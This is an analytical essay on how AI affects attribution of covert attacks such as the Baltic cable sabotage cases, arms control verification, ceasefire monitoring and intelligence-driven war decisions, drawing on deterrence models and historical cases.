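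The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the satellite imagery industry. A fixed delay on publishing images would be harder to abuse than an indefinite hold, provided the government could not extend it. If a company had photographed the Cuban sites on 14 October 1962, as the American spy plane did, a 96-hour delay would have made the images public on 18 October, before Kennedy had settled on a blockade. A 14-day delay would have kept them private until 28 October, the day Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. Today, a delay would work only if Chinese companies observed the same one.

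## Does better attribution deter covert attacks?

A threat to punish an attacker works only if the victim can tell who attacked. Governments use saboteurs, hackers and proxies (armed groups that fight on another state's behalf) partly because their attacks are hard to trace. Such attacks are a form of gray-zone action, hostile action kept below open war and often deniable. AI should make attribution (establishing who carried out a hostile act) easier, which should usually strengthen deterrence. But some improvements in attribution can weaken deterrence, and governments often do little even when they know the culprit.

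### Cables in the Baltic

Covert attackers leave traces in many places. A coast guard may have a ship's track, a bank may have a record of a payment to its owner, and a satellite company may have a picture of the ship without its anchor. Software can connect these records much faster than people can. After a cyberattack, it can also compare the malicious code with thousands of earlier samples.

Northern European countries already use AI to protect undersea cables. In January 2025 the Joint Expeditionary Force, a group of ten countries led by Britain, activated a system called Nordic Warden. It combines ships' broadcast positions with other data to calculate the risk from each ship that enters any of 22 areas, according to the UK government's *Joint Expeditionary Force activates UK-led reaction system*. If a ship looks suspicious, the system tracks it in real time and warns the ten countries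 and NATO. Operators also entered into the system known ships of Russia's "shadow fleet", the tankers it uses to avoid sanctions.

Five ships have been at the centre of the main Baltic cases since 2023:

| Date of damage | Ship | What broke | Was it deliberate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Newnew Polar Bear | A gas pipeline and telecommunications cables | China called it an accident in a storm |
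| November 2024 | Yi Peng 3 | Two telecommunications cables | Swedish accident investigators could not tell |
| December 2024 | Eagle S | A power cable and four telecommunications cables | No court appears to have decided |
| January 2025 | Vezhen | One telecommunications cable | Swedish prosecutors concluded that it was an accident |
| December 2025 | Fitburg | Two telecommunications cables | A Finnish court found that it was |

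The last two incidents happened after Nordic Warden began operating, and no public account appears to credit it with flagging either ship. The system may still be useful, since nobody knows how many attacks it discouraged. NATO also stepped up its patrols in the month the system started, so any deterrent effect would be hard to separate from the effect of the patrols.

Investigators identified a suspect ship within two weeks in every case. Finding out whether the crew had meant to cause the damage was much harder. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Finsk etterforskning er ferdig* reports that investigators in the Fitburg case found a drag mark several kilometres long on the seabed along the ship's route. The mark tied the ship to the damage, but the crew could still blame an accident or a hidden fault. According to Demokraatti's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta* (2026), the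 court found that the anchor's locking mechanism worked and that the anchor had been up when the ship left St Petersburg the day before. Ship-tracking software could not have established either fact.

On 5 November 2026 the court sentenced the Russian captain to three and a half years in prison and an Azerbaijani crew member to two years and ten months. Both deny wrongdoing, and the captain will appeal, according to gCaptain's *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member* (2026). The court also found that the anchor went down in Russian territorial waters (Perälä, *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta Suomenlahden kaapelirikoista*, 2026). The location is suggestive, but it does not show that anyone in Moscow gave an order.

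Software may be more useful for interrupting an attack than for identifying the attacker afterwards. The Fitburg dragged its anchor about 130 kilometres over several hours, crossing nine cables and a gas pipe. A warning in the first hour could have let a patrol boat stop the ship before it reached most of them.

### How one aggressive suspect protects another

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a state that faces several possible attackers. One of them may get a chance to attack, and decides whether to take it. The victim then sees some evidence, estimates how likely each suspect is to be guilty, and retaliates only if it is fairly sure, because it is worse off if it hits an innocent country.

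The evidence can lead a victim to miss an attack, see one that never happened, or blame the wrong suspect. Iran blamed faulty parts for more than a year while the Stuxnet computer worm was breaking its centrifuges. In 1998 American investigators blamed Iraq for a series of intrusions into military computers that were the work of three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. The United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the intrusions seemed to originate.

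Suppose a country has two suspects, X and Y, and each attacks in 10 percent of months. The evidence points to the attacker 80 percent of the time and to the other suspect 20 percent. The victim retaliates when it is at least 75 percent sure. If the evidence points to Y, there is an 80 percent chance that Y is guilty, so the victim retaliates.

Now suppose X becomes more aggressive and attacks in 30 percent of months. The evidence wrongly points to Y in 6 percent of months and correctly points to Y in 8 percent. When the evidence points to Y, the chance that Y is guilty is therefore 8 divided by 14, or 57 percent, and the victim no longer retaliates. Y could then increase its attacks to 22 percent of months before the evidence against it was again strong enough to justify retaliation. Those extra attacks would also reduce the chance that evidence against X is right from 92 to about 85 percent.

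A government that threatens only its most aggressive enemy may therefore encourage the others. Baliga and colleagues criticize the 2018 American cyber strategy for this, because it concentrated on Russia and China. More accurate attribution would help in this example. If the evidence were right 95 percent of the time, evidence against Y would be right 86 percent of the time even with X so aggressive, and Y would again have to expect retaliation.

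### Which improvements help

Baliga and colleagues prove that some improvements always strengthen deterrence in their model and give examples in which others weaken it:

| Change in the victim's intelligence | Effect on deterrence |
|---|---|
| It has fewer false alarms | Never weakens it |
| It detects more attacks whose culprit is clear | Never weakens it |
| It detects more attacks of every kind and identifies culprits as well as before | Never weakens it |
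| It misses attacks that it would otherwise have blamed on the wrong suspect | Never weakens it |
| It detects more attacks whose culprit is unclear | Can weaken it |
| It refines evidence that was already strong enough for retaliation | Can weaken it |

In their example, which uses invented figures, Israel and Saudi Arabia can each attack Iran, and Iran retaliates when it is more than 75 percent sure who did it. At first, Iran fails to detect a third of each country's attacks. All the Israeli attacks it detects look Israeli, but so do half of the Saudi attacks it detects. Israel takes 80 percent of its chances to attack, and Saudi Arabia takes 50 percent. An attack that looks Israeli is therefore Israeli 76 percent of the time, and one that looks Saudi is always Saudi, so Iran retaliates in either case.

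Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones appear to come from Saudi Arabia. Evidence against Saudi Arabia is now right only 38 percent of the time. Iran stops acting on it, and Saudi Arabia starts attacking whenever it can. Some of the extra Saudi attacks appear to come from Israel, so evidence against Israel is also right less than 75 percent of the time. In the end, Israel and Saudi Arabia both attack at every opportunity, and Iran never retaliates.

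In the other example, the United States needs to be at least 50 percent sure that an apparent attack from North Korean servers is real. It then discovers a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, which it can find in a quarter of North Korean attacks. When the snippet is missing, American confidence drops from 50 to 40 percent. North Korea exploits this doubt by attacking at a third of its opportunities instead of a quarter. An AI system that was very good at recognising one group's habits could have the same effect.

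Both examples assume that attackers know what the victim can detect. An improvement in detection that stays secret can only help the victim. A victim can also do better by committing to a retaliation policy in advance. In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), Baliga and colleagues recommend retaliating hard when the origin of an attack is clear and holding back when it isn't.

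When a Baltic cable is damaged, the most convincing alternative to sabotage is usually an accident. Fishing gear and anchors cause most of the world's 150 to 200 cable faults a year, nearly all of them by mistake. In the model, an accident that looks like sabotage is a false alarm, and reducing false alarms is one of the safe improvements. Software that quickly identified accidents, like the Vezhen's, could therefore strengthen deterrence by making the remaining cases look more suspicious.

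### When the culprit is known

The model assumes that a victim who is sure of the culprit will want to retaliate. Real governments also need proof they can show to a court or to allies, and they have to be willing to respond. AI mainly helps governments become more confident about who the culprit is. It can help with proof if it leads investigators to evidence that others can check, but an unexplained score from a classifier will persuade few judges.

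Identifying the ship responsible for an incident may have few consequences, as the Eagle S case shows. The tanker, part of the shadow fleet, broke the cables on Christmas Day 2024. Finnish officers boarded it within a day, so there was hardly any doubt about which ship was responsible. In October 2025, a Helsinki court dismissed the case against three of its officers, ruling that Finland had no jurisdiction. Henrik Ringbom, a professor of maritime law, said this meant that "no one can do anything about it" if a ship's flag state does not care. An appeal court unanimously reversed the decision in August 2026, but the three men had already left Finland, according to *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks* (Martin, 2026).

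Even a conviction would not have proved that Russia was responsible. EJIL: Talk!'s *Has the Eagle Landed?* (2026) notes that the ship flew the Cook Islands flag, its master was Georgian, and the two other accused were Georgian and Indian. NATO sent more frigates, aircraft and naval drones to the Baltic, according to MarineLink's *Finnish Police Suspect Four People in Subsea Cable Breach* (2026). These patrols may make sabotage harder, but they do not punish anyone for earlier damage.

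A simple calculation shows why the victim's willingness to retaliate matters so much. Suppose an attacker gains 1 from a covert attack and loses 5 if the victim retaliates. The victim has a 90 percent chance of detecting the attack, a 60 percent chance of identifying the attacker if it detects the attack, and a 30 percent chance of retaliating if it identifies the attacker. The attacker's expected loss is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 5, or about 0.8, so the attack is worthwhile. If AI raises the chance of identification to 90 percent, the expected loss rises to about 1.2, which is enough to deter the attack. But if the victim retaliates only 10 percent of the time, the expected loss is less than 0.5 even with perfect identification, so the attack is still worthwhile.

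The threat to cables has continued despite the prosecutions. Western officials say Russia's military tried in 2026 to test new technology for disabling undersea cables, and the CIA reportedly warned Poland that Russia might damage cables between Europe and the United States, according to Meduza's *Finnish court sentences Russian captain to 3.5 years* (2026).

Trials could even make a stronger response less likely. In Baliga and colleagues' model, giving the victim a milder way to retaliate can weaken deterrence, because the victim may choose it over a harsher one. Jailing two sailors is a very mild punishment for a state. In the Baltic, though, the alternative was usually to punish nobody, so the Fitburg sentences probably help slightly. They give other captains a reason to refuse such work, or at least to charge more for it.

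### Does certainty remove an excuse for restraint?

Doubt about who attacked can give a government a reason not to retaliate. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that states use proxies partly to pursue limited aims without confronting each other directly. Their example is eastern Ukraine, where Russia fought largely through local forces from 2014 to 2022. They argue that Russia caused the escalation with NATO by abandoning this approach and invading openly. In their view, AI could erode deniability by speeding up decisions and putting autonomous weapons into proxy wars, but it could also make proxies cheaper to use and harder to trace.

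The Ukrainian case is weaker evidence than it looks, because Western governments knew quite early that Russian soldiers were fighting there. In July 2014 a missile shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. By 2018 a Dutch-led investigation had publicly traced the missile system to a Russian army brigade. Western governments responded with sanctions, diplomatic pressure and a criminal trial, but none used force. They had strong reasons to avoid a war with a nuclear power whether or not Russia could deny involvement. Despite the restraint between the great powers, more than 14,000 people died in the conflict in Ukraine before the full invasion.

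Carson's work on covert wars suggests that certainty about who carried out an attack is more likely to cause escalation when the public shares it. The danger that governments will retaliate because AI has made them too certain seems smaller than the danger that they will be certain and wrong.

### Attacks built to fool a classifier

In a false-flag operation, an attacker tries to make someone else look guilty. American officials say Russian military hackers used North Korean internet addresses when they attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. Russian hackers have also used Iranian tools to break into organisations in the Middle East. Baliga and colleagues find that the best country to imitate is an already aggressive one whose own attacks are easy to detect and identify. Better attribution of one country's attacks can therefore make that country a more useful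 disguise.

In the earlier example with 95 percent accuracy, evidence against Y was right 86 percent of the time. Suppose X disguises half of its attacks so well that they always look like Y's. Evidence against Y is then right only 38 percent of the time. A victim that doesn't know about the disguise will retaliate against Y and usually be wrong. If it does know, it will stop retaliating against Y, which leaves Y free to attack.

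AI probably makes such disguises easier. A language model can write code in another group's style and add comments in that group's language, and an attacker can test the result on its own classifier before using it. Investigators should therefore give more weight to evidence that is hard to fake. Copying a few lines of code is easy, but a government that wanted to frame Russia for damage done with an anchor would need a ship, a crew willing to risk prison and a convincing voyage from a Russian port.

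A victim can also keep secret which clues its software uses, so attackers don't know what to forge. But it may then not be able to show its allies why it is sure, and they may refuse to help punish the attacker.

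## Can AI monitoring support arms control and ceasefires?

Unlike a suspect in a sabotage investigation, a rival under an arms control agreement may help with monitoring by admitting inspectors to its bases or leaving its missiles where satellites can see them. This cooperation can prove that the rival is keeping its promises, but it can also expose the rival's weaknesses. AI makes it easier to detect cheating from a distance, but it can also extract more secrets from the data that monitors collect.

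### A deal without inspectors

States arm even when both sides would save money by agreeing on limits. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states refuse the necessary monitoring because of a transparency-security trade-off: monitoring that proves compliance can also reveal weaknesses that a rival could attack. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state could remove that fear by giving its rival enough access.

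In their model, state B may try to arm, and state A may respond with war, sanctions or weapons of its own. Under a deal, B agrees not to arm and A gives it a larger share of whatever they dispute. If B admits no inspectors, such a deal is possible only if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | What a gain next period is worth compared with the same gain now | 0.95 |
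| λ | The chance that one period of secret arming succeeds | 0.1 |
| k | What one period of arming costs B | 0.05 |
| S | The surplus that both sides save by avoiding arms and conflict, which is the most A can offer B as a reward | 3 |
| G | How much better off B would be with the new weapons than after being caught | 8 |
| τ | The chance per period that A detects B's arming | To be found |

The right side of the condition is B's temptation to cheat, which is 0.95 × 0.1 × 8 − 0.05 = 0.71. The left side is what B risks by cheating. B loses the reward of 3 if its weapons succeed, because they end the deal, or if they fail and A detects the attempt, so the left side is 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 3, or 0.285 + 2.565τ. The deal therefore holds if τ, A's chance of catching B in each period, is at least about 17 percent.

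This requirement is modest. If A only just met it, a state that cheated in every period would still have about a 40 percent chance of finishing its weapons before being caught. The risk is still enough to deter cheating, because the state would lose too much if caught.

The chance of detection that A needs depends heavily on the weapon. If secret arming were twice as likely to succeed, A would need a 39 percent chance of detecting it. If the weapons were worth half as much to B, 2 percent would be enough. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect a limit of 100 nuclear weapons to need less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons would change the balance of power less.

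The simplest way AI can help is by raising τ, the chance of catching cheating. If better software raised the chance that A's satellites would catch cheating from 5 percent to 17 percent, the two states could make a deal without inspectors.

### When inspectors learn too much

If A cannot see enough from outside, B can let inspectors in, but A may then prefer to attack using what the inspectors learn. In the example, everything in dispute is worth 20 over the long run. Suppose a conflict would be worth 12 to A and 5 to B while B stays closed. By Coe and Vaynman's condition for deals with inspectors, no deal is possible if inspections raise the value of a conflict to A above about 14.25, because too little would then be left to persuade B to stay open.

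Suppose A's satellites catch cheating 5 percent of the time, and each further percentage point from inspections shifts 0.1 of the value of a conflict from B to A. B can safely allow inspections that raise detection to about 27 percent. A needs about 23 percent, which is more than before because a weakened B has more to gain from arming. A deal is therefore possible. If each point shifted 0.25 instead, B could safely allow detection to reach only 14 percent, and there would be no deal.

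Debs and Monteiro showed how secret arming can lead to preventive war. Coe and Vaynman add that the arming stays secret partly because the inspecting state cannot credibly promise not to exploit what its inspectors see.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States had little reason to trust its ability to detect the suspension, because Iraq had hidden most of its biological weapons programme for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

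Only very intrusive inspections could have reassured Washington. But the Iraqi office that concealed the weapons programmes also protected Saddam, and the palaces that inspectors wanted to search were his homes. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam obstructed the inspectors at these sensitive sites, and senior American officials concluded that he had weapons to hide.

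Coe and Vaynman say that without this trade-off the United States and Iraq would have avoided the 2003 war. That seems too confident. Removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, and inspectors entered his palaces again in late 2002. Even perfect inspections would not have satisfied officials who wanted him gone whatever weapons he had.

Their evidence from the 1920s and 1930s is more convincing, because the same governments agreed to limit some weapons and not others. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, where spies and journalists could count them, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and conscription gave armies large hidden reserves, so limits on air and land forces required inspections. Britain refused inspections partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low,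 a shortage one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had learned of the shortage, it would have doubted Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany. American officials feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

US-Soviet talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made inspectors unnecessary. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did need inspectors, because these missiles were small and mobile. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The final treaty gave inspectors much narrower access.

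Soviet leaders had also decided by then that their generals were exaggerating the danger of inspections. The trade-off became milder partly because a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, judged it differently, so its effect is hard to separate from ordinary politics. The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the cases important, but the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that spending.

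### What a yes or no gives away

AI eases the trade-off when it finds violations in satellite images a state can already take, since the other side has to reveal nothing more. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, suggests two further tests for any monitoring technology: whether a state can show that it controls the information it collects, and how the technology affects concealment. AI does less well on both, because it is hard to prove what a program has inferred and because AI can help a cheater design decoys.

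When monitors need access, they can limit what they collect. The 1987 treaty let the United States install a sensor at a Soviet missile factory. The sensor showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles. Inspectors also used equipment that told missile types apart by the neutrons each type gave off, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

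An AI monitor might be a program inside a base that examines raw video and sends out only "compliant" or "not compliant". The host would worry that the program leaked the video, and the other side would worry that the host had rigged it. Cryptography offers a partial remedy, the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. But *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) warns that the question itself can reveal secrets. For example, publicly asking whether the north tunnel holds fewer than 13 missiles reveals that the tunnel exists.

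Repeated answers also reveal more together than any one does alone. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one possibility from a million. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement in which the United States and China declare their largest AI training runs to each other. Even brief reports on chip use could reveal a laboratory's schedule if an analyst combined them with data on electricity use, hiring and supplies. A rival could also store the reports and search them years later with better software.

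Daley fears a vicious circle in which the monitored state releases less data because it worries about what AI could infer, its rival becomes less sure that the state is complying, and opponents of the agreement at home demand more access. He concludes that better monitoring technology can make agreement harder.

It need not do so in the example above, where what matters is how much B loses for each point of detection. If AI doubled both the detection and the leakage from each visit, B could halve the number of visits and be no worse off. AI does harm when it increases leakage more than detection, or when it extracts new secrets from data that B has already handed over. Daley recommends limits on how long monitors keep data, tests of how much leaks when analysts combine that data with other sources, and records that the monitored state can audit. He accepts that these measures would only slow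 the circle, because no agreement can control what intelligence agencies learn elsewhere.

### Satellites in place of inspectors

The New START treaty allowed 18 inspections a year, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and opposes intrusive inspections. In November 2025, three months before the treaty expired, Igor Morić of Princeton University and Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists proposed an interim agreement that satellites could verify. Both countries would keep the treaty's limits and resume exchanging data about their forces. They would also go further than tolerating each other's national technical means, by deliberately displaying weapons to them:

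| Weapons | What the host does | What the other side sees | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | Opens a chosen silo during a chosen period | Whether there is a missile inside | A dummy or a cover |
| Warheads on a missile | Uncovers the missile's front section as a satellite passes | The number of cones that could hold warheads | Which cones are decoys |
| Bombers | Paints a code on each aircraft | The number, type and identity of aircraft | Aircraft under cover |
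| Mobile launchers | Marks and displays those at their base | The number at the base | Launchers on patrol |
| Warheads in storage | Blocks the gates, or covers the roads with compacted sand | Tracks and other signs of movement | A few warheads moved between satellite passes |

AI has the clearest role in counting bombers. Radar satellites would watch air bases at night and through cloud, and an algorithm would find, classify and count the aircraft. When the sky cleared, the algorithm would direct a sharper camera to read the codes painted on them. Morić and Korda illustrate the method with 2020 radar images of a Russian air base. At warhead storage sites, software would compare successive radar images and alert analysts to unusual activity. People would do most of the remaining work, such as choosing a silo and deciding whether an explanation was believable.

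AI monitoring software needs examples to learn from. Pictures of parked bombers are plentiful, but there are few labelled pictures of a state secretly moving warheads. Other kinds of verification have the same problem. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026) describes a model that estimates the size of very small nuclear tests from the radiation they leave behind, and says that training data from real tests is not expected to be readily available. The United States and Russia could create some of the missing pictures of warhead movements by moving dummy warheads on agreed dates while the other side's satellites photographed them.

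Satellite images cannot distinguish a warhead from a decoy, but they can show the maximum number of warheads on a missile. If a missile has four cones, it carries at most four warheads. Commercial images of a submarine with open hatches were not sharp enough for Morić and Korda to tell whether the tubes held missiles or only protective seals. American spy satellites capture about three times more detail.

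Remote monitoring was partly tested after Russia suspended its participation in New START. American officials could still say that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits, but they also reported that it "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists. They could use satellites and other intelligence to rule out a large build-up but not a small violation. In Coe and Vaynman's model this may be enough, since a state with more than 1,500 warheads gains little from a few more.

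A state that does not want to cooperate can hide a lot. Korda recalls in an article for the Carnegie Corporation of New York that China covered some missile silos under construction with inflatable domes like those used over tennis courts. His colleague Hans Kristensen found the site anyway, with the help of a clip from Chinese state television. China's foreign ministry said in February 2026 that the country would not join nuclear disarmament talks for now.

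Morić and Korda argue that displaying weapons to satellites would reveal little, because a camera hundreds of kilometres away cannot show how a warhead is built. That is a good answer to fears about exposing weapon designs, but not to fears about exposing where weapons are. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed several Russian bombers parked in the open. Russia could reasonably hesitate to help anyone track individual aircraft, even if it trusted the United States not to attack them.

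Governments would also have to agree on how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number was based on seismology. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

### Who broke the ceasefire?

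Monitors may have months to detect a missile silo under construction, but a soldier can break a ceasefire in a second. Monitors have to detect the violation and work out who was responsible, and then someone has to act on their findings. Sensors and software help most with detection.

The longest recent test of technology-assisted ceasefire monitoring was in eastern Ukraine. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, to which both Russia and Ukraine belong, sent unarmed monitors there in 2014. They patrolled by day and used drones, satellite images and fixed cameras to cover places they could not reach and hours when it was too dangerous to patrol. The mission recorded about 400,000 ceasefire violations in 2017 and about 94,000 in 2021, counting each explosion and burst of gunfire separately.

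The mission's equipment was vulnerable. The mission stopped flying its long-range drones in 2016 after losing several, and resumed in 2018. That August, a drone filmed trucks crossing the Russian border at night on a dirt track with no border post. In October, the mission lost a drone that was following a convoy near the border, and France and Germany said the evidence pointed to Russia and the separatists it backed. Jamming also disrupted many flights by smaller drones.

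The monitors usually reported what they saw and heard without saying which side had broken the ceasefire. Even with a mandate to assign blame, they would often have struggled to do so. In places the trenches were only a few hundred metres apart, so a microphone that located a mortar to within a kilometre could not show whose it was.

Missing data can also make the victim look guilty. Suppose X fires once, Y fires once in reply, and the sensors record 70 percent of all shots. In 21 percent of such exchanges, they will miss X's shot and record only Y's. If better sensors and software raised the share of shots recorded to 95 percent, that figure would fall to about 5 percent. AI could make it considerably easier to assign blame correctly, provided that neither side could jam one set of sensors more than the other.

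The mission's greatest weakness was that it had no power to punish the violations it found. Russian and Ukrainian officers had a joint centre for dealing with violations, but Russia withdrew its officers in December 2017. Shooting fell sharply in the summer of 2020, after the two sides agreed on stricter rules that included disciplining soldiers who broke the ceasefire. The monitors had already been counting violations for years, so the drop probably came from commanders' orders.

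The mission also faced the transparency-security trade-off, since cameras that record violations also record military positions. It closed in 2022 after Russia blocked its renewal. Later that year, a court in Russian-controlled Luhansk sentenced two of the mission's Ukrainian staff to 13 years in prison for treason. Replacing people with sensors would remove the danger to staff, but it would not remove the suspicion that monitoring helps the enemy.

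### Ceasefires in 2025 and 2026

Recent ceasefires have had the same difficulty turning evidence into action. UN peacekeepers in Lebanon counted about 10,000 Israeli violations of the country's airspace and territory in the year after the November 2024 ceasefire, but the violations continued. In Gaza, the United States set up a coordination centre in October 2025 and flew drones to watch the ceasefire. A year later, Southey (2026) described the situation in *The Ceaseless Ceasefire* as neither all-out war nor peace. The American limits on commercial satellite images also make independent checks harder, and a ceasefire that relied on such images would need a guaranteed supply.

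A dispute over a landmine helped to end a ceasefire between Thailand and Cambodia. The mine injured Thai soldiers on the border in November 2025. Thailand said that Cambodia had laid it recently, while Cambodia said it was left over from an old war. Thailand suspended the agreement, and heavy fighting resumed in December although regional observers were present. Radar satellites can sometimes detect disturbed ground, a method Morić and Korda propose for monitoring warhead stores, but forest would make this difficult along the border.

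Plans for Ukraine at least cover all three tasks. In January 2026 Ukraine's supporters declared in Paris that the United States would lead a continuous monitoring system if the fighting stopped. A special commission would assign responsibility for violations and decide how to respond. A planned force led by Britain and France could also defend itself against Russian attacks, according to UNITED24 Media's *European Peacekeepers Could Return Fire Against Russian Forces in Ukraine After Ceasefire*. Violations would then have consequences that they lacked before 2022, but a wrong finding would also be more dangerous, since troops might act on it.

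Drones make ceasefire rules harder to write. *Integrating Uncrewed Aerial Systems into Ceasefire Agreements* (Khotcholava, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, sets out options for mediators and monitors. If an agreement allows each side to fly surveillance drones, soldiers may mistake one for an attack, but if it bans them, each side loses its own view of the other and has to trust the monitors.

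None of the plans for Ukraine has been tested, because there was still no general ceasefire in mid-November 2026. Russian, Ukrainian and American delegations met in Abu Dhabi that month and agreed in principle only on a prisoner exchange, according to the 15 November edition of Vigil Consilium's *Global weekly brief* (2026).

In late October, a local ceasefire at Oleshky, in southern Ukraine, held long enough for an aid delivery and an evacuation. The 1 November edition of Vigil Consilium's *Global weekly brief* (2026) noted that the ceasefire had no published text, named monitor or official count of violations. Both sides could see whether the aid and the evacuees got through. Russia then proposed a similar operation in Kostiantynivka, a front-line city, but Ukraine refused.

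## Do improvements in intelligence change whether wars happen?

Monitors in eastern Ukraine recorded hundreds of thousands of ceasefire violations but could not stop the fighting. Sceptics think that intelligence about rivals is similarly unable to prevent war. In the strongest version of their case, leaders go to war for political reasons that information does not change, they ignore or distort intelligence that does not suit them, and rivals adapt until any advantage from better intelligence disappears. Each of these claims could be true without the others, but if all three are true, AI will change how states watch each other without changing how often they fight.

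### The decision to invade Iraq

Paul Pillar coordinated American intelligence assessments of Iraq from 2000 to 2005. He later wrote that nobody in the Bush administration asked him for one until a year into the war, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Pillar of Truth* (2006). It was Congress that requested the best-known assessment, the estimate of Iraq's weapons issued in October 2002. By then military planning was almost a year old, as documents collected in National Security Archive's *The Iraq War -- Part I* (2010) show:

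| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2001 | On President Bush's instructions, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld orders a plan to remove Iraq's government |
| 28 December 2001 | General Tommy Franks briefs Bush on an invasion with 275,000 troops |
| October 2002 | The intelligence agencies issue their estimate, and Congress authorises war |
| November 2002 | UN weapons inspectors return to Iraq |
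| Early March 2003 | The United States refuses to let the inspections continue |
| 20 March 2003 | The invasion begins |

Britain's official Iraq Inquiry (2016) concluded that Bush had decided by the end of 2001 to pursue regime change. It also found that weapons inspectors were reporting better cooperation from Iraq when the United States lost patience. This is the sceptics' best evidence, because the inspectors were collecting the information that a government worried about Iraqi weapons would want, and the United States would not wait for it.

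However, the dates are weaker evidence than they seem. Armies plan for many wars that governments never choose to fight, and Bush wrote in his memoirs that he wanted the plans to strengthen his diplomacy. He said in 2006 that he had acted because "the data showed" that Saddam Hussein probably had banned weapons. That belief predated the plans. Pillar accepts that the Clinton administration and most Western governments had shared it, and Time reported that Rumsfeld's talking points for a November 2001 meeting with Franks included the line "Focus on WMD". The October estimate came too late to explain the planning, but earlier intelligence may have contributed to it.

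A more accurate intelligence estimate would probably not have prevented the Iraq War. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Book Review* (2008), which discusses a book by Richard Betts, notes that a better report would have stressed how circumstantial the evidence was, but could not have concluded that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. Software might have shown that many reports of mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, which would have weakened the case against Iraq but not refuted it.

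Britain might have been easier to dissuade. Its lawyers had advised that it could not go to war for regime change, so the government made disarming Iraq its official aim. An estimate full of doubts about the weapons would have badly damaged its case for war. Better intelligence could therefore have changed which countries invaded Iraq, even if the United States had invaded anyway.

### Two governments and one reactor

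In the Yale Journal of International Affairs' *Intelligence and U.S. Foreign Policy*, Pillar says that intelligence "is not the deciding factor" in major decisions, though he counts it among the influences on a leader's picture of the world. Bush's later decisions suggest that it can matter more than that.

In 2007 Israel showed the White House evidence that Syria was secretly building a nuclear reactor, and asked the United States to bomb it. President George W. Bush wrote in his memoir that he refused because the CIA was confident that the building was a reactor but much less confident that Syria had a weapons programme. That December, American agencies reported that Iran had stopped work on nuclear weapons in 2003, and Bush wrote that he could no longer justify attacking Iran's nuclear sites. His memoir may flatter him, and he was already fighting two wars, which may also have discouraged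 him from attacking. But if his account is even partly true, his agencies' findings twice helped persuade him not to attack, even though he had earlier been willing to invade Iraq.

Israel had much the same evidence about the Syrian reactor as the United States, and bombed it in September 2007. Goldfarb and Lindsay's *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) helps explain why the two governments acted differently. It distinguishes prediction, which is filling in missing information, from judgement, which is deciding what each outcome is worth. A machine could have given both governments the same probability that Syria was building a bomb, but each would still have had to decide how much risk to accept. Israel, which borders Syria, had reason to accept less than the United States.

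Goldfarb and Lindsay expect the need for human judgement to grow as AI makes prediction easier, because the two are used together. In their account, machines do best at tasks with plentiful data and a clear goal, such as logistics, while people do best where data are scarce and the goal is disputed, as in strategy. Intelligence work falls in between, because agencies have huge amounts of data but often disagree about what matters.

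Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote this in 2020, before language models could draft a strategy and argue for it, so machines can now help with more of the judgement. Somebody still has to decide what a province or an ally is worth. That need for human judgement is a good argument against expecting AI to settle questions of war and peace by itself. It gives less support to the claim that information does not alter decisions, because a leader's choice can depend on a prediction. If Bush had received stronger evidence of a Syrian weapons programme, he might have ordered the attack.

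### Leaders who hear what they want

In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts (1978) argued that intelligence failures are inevitable and blamed the major ones mainly on leaders' psychology. Analysts usually had the relevant data, and leaders often heard correct estimates and dismissed them. Betts also doubted the usual remedies, such as appointing a devil's advocate, because leaders have too little time to use them and the remedies can create new problems. A language model can save analysts time by writing the opposing case in seconds, but leaders still need time to consider it.

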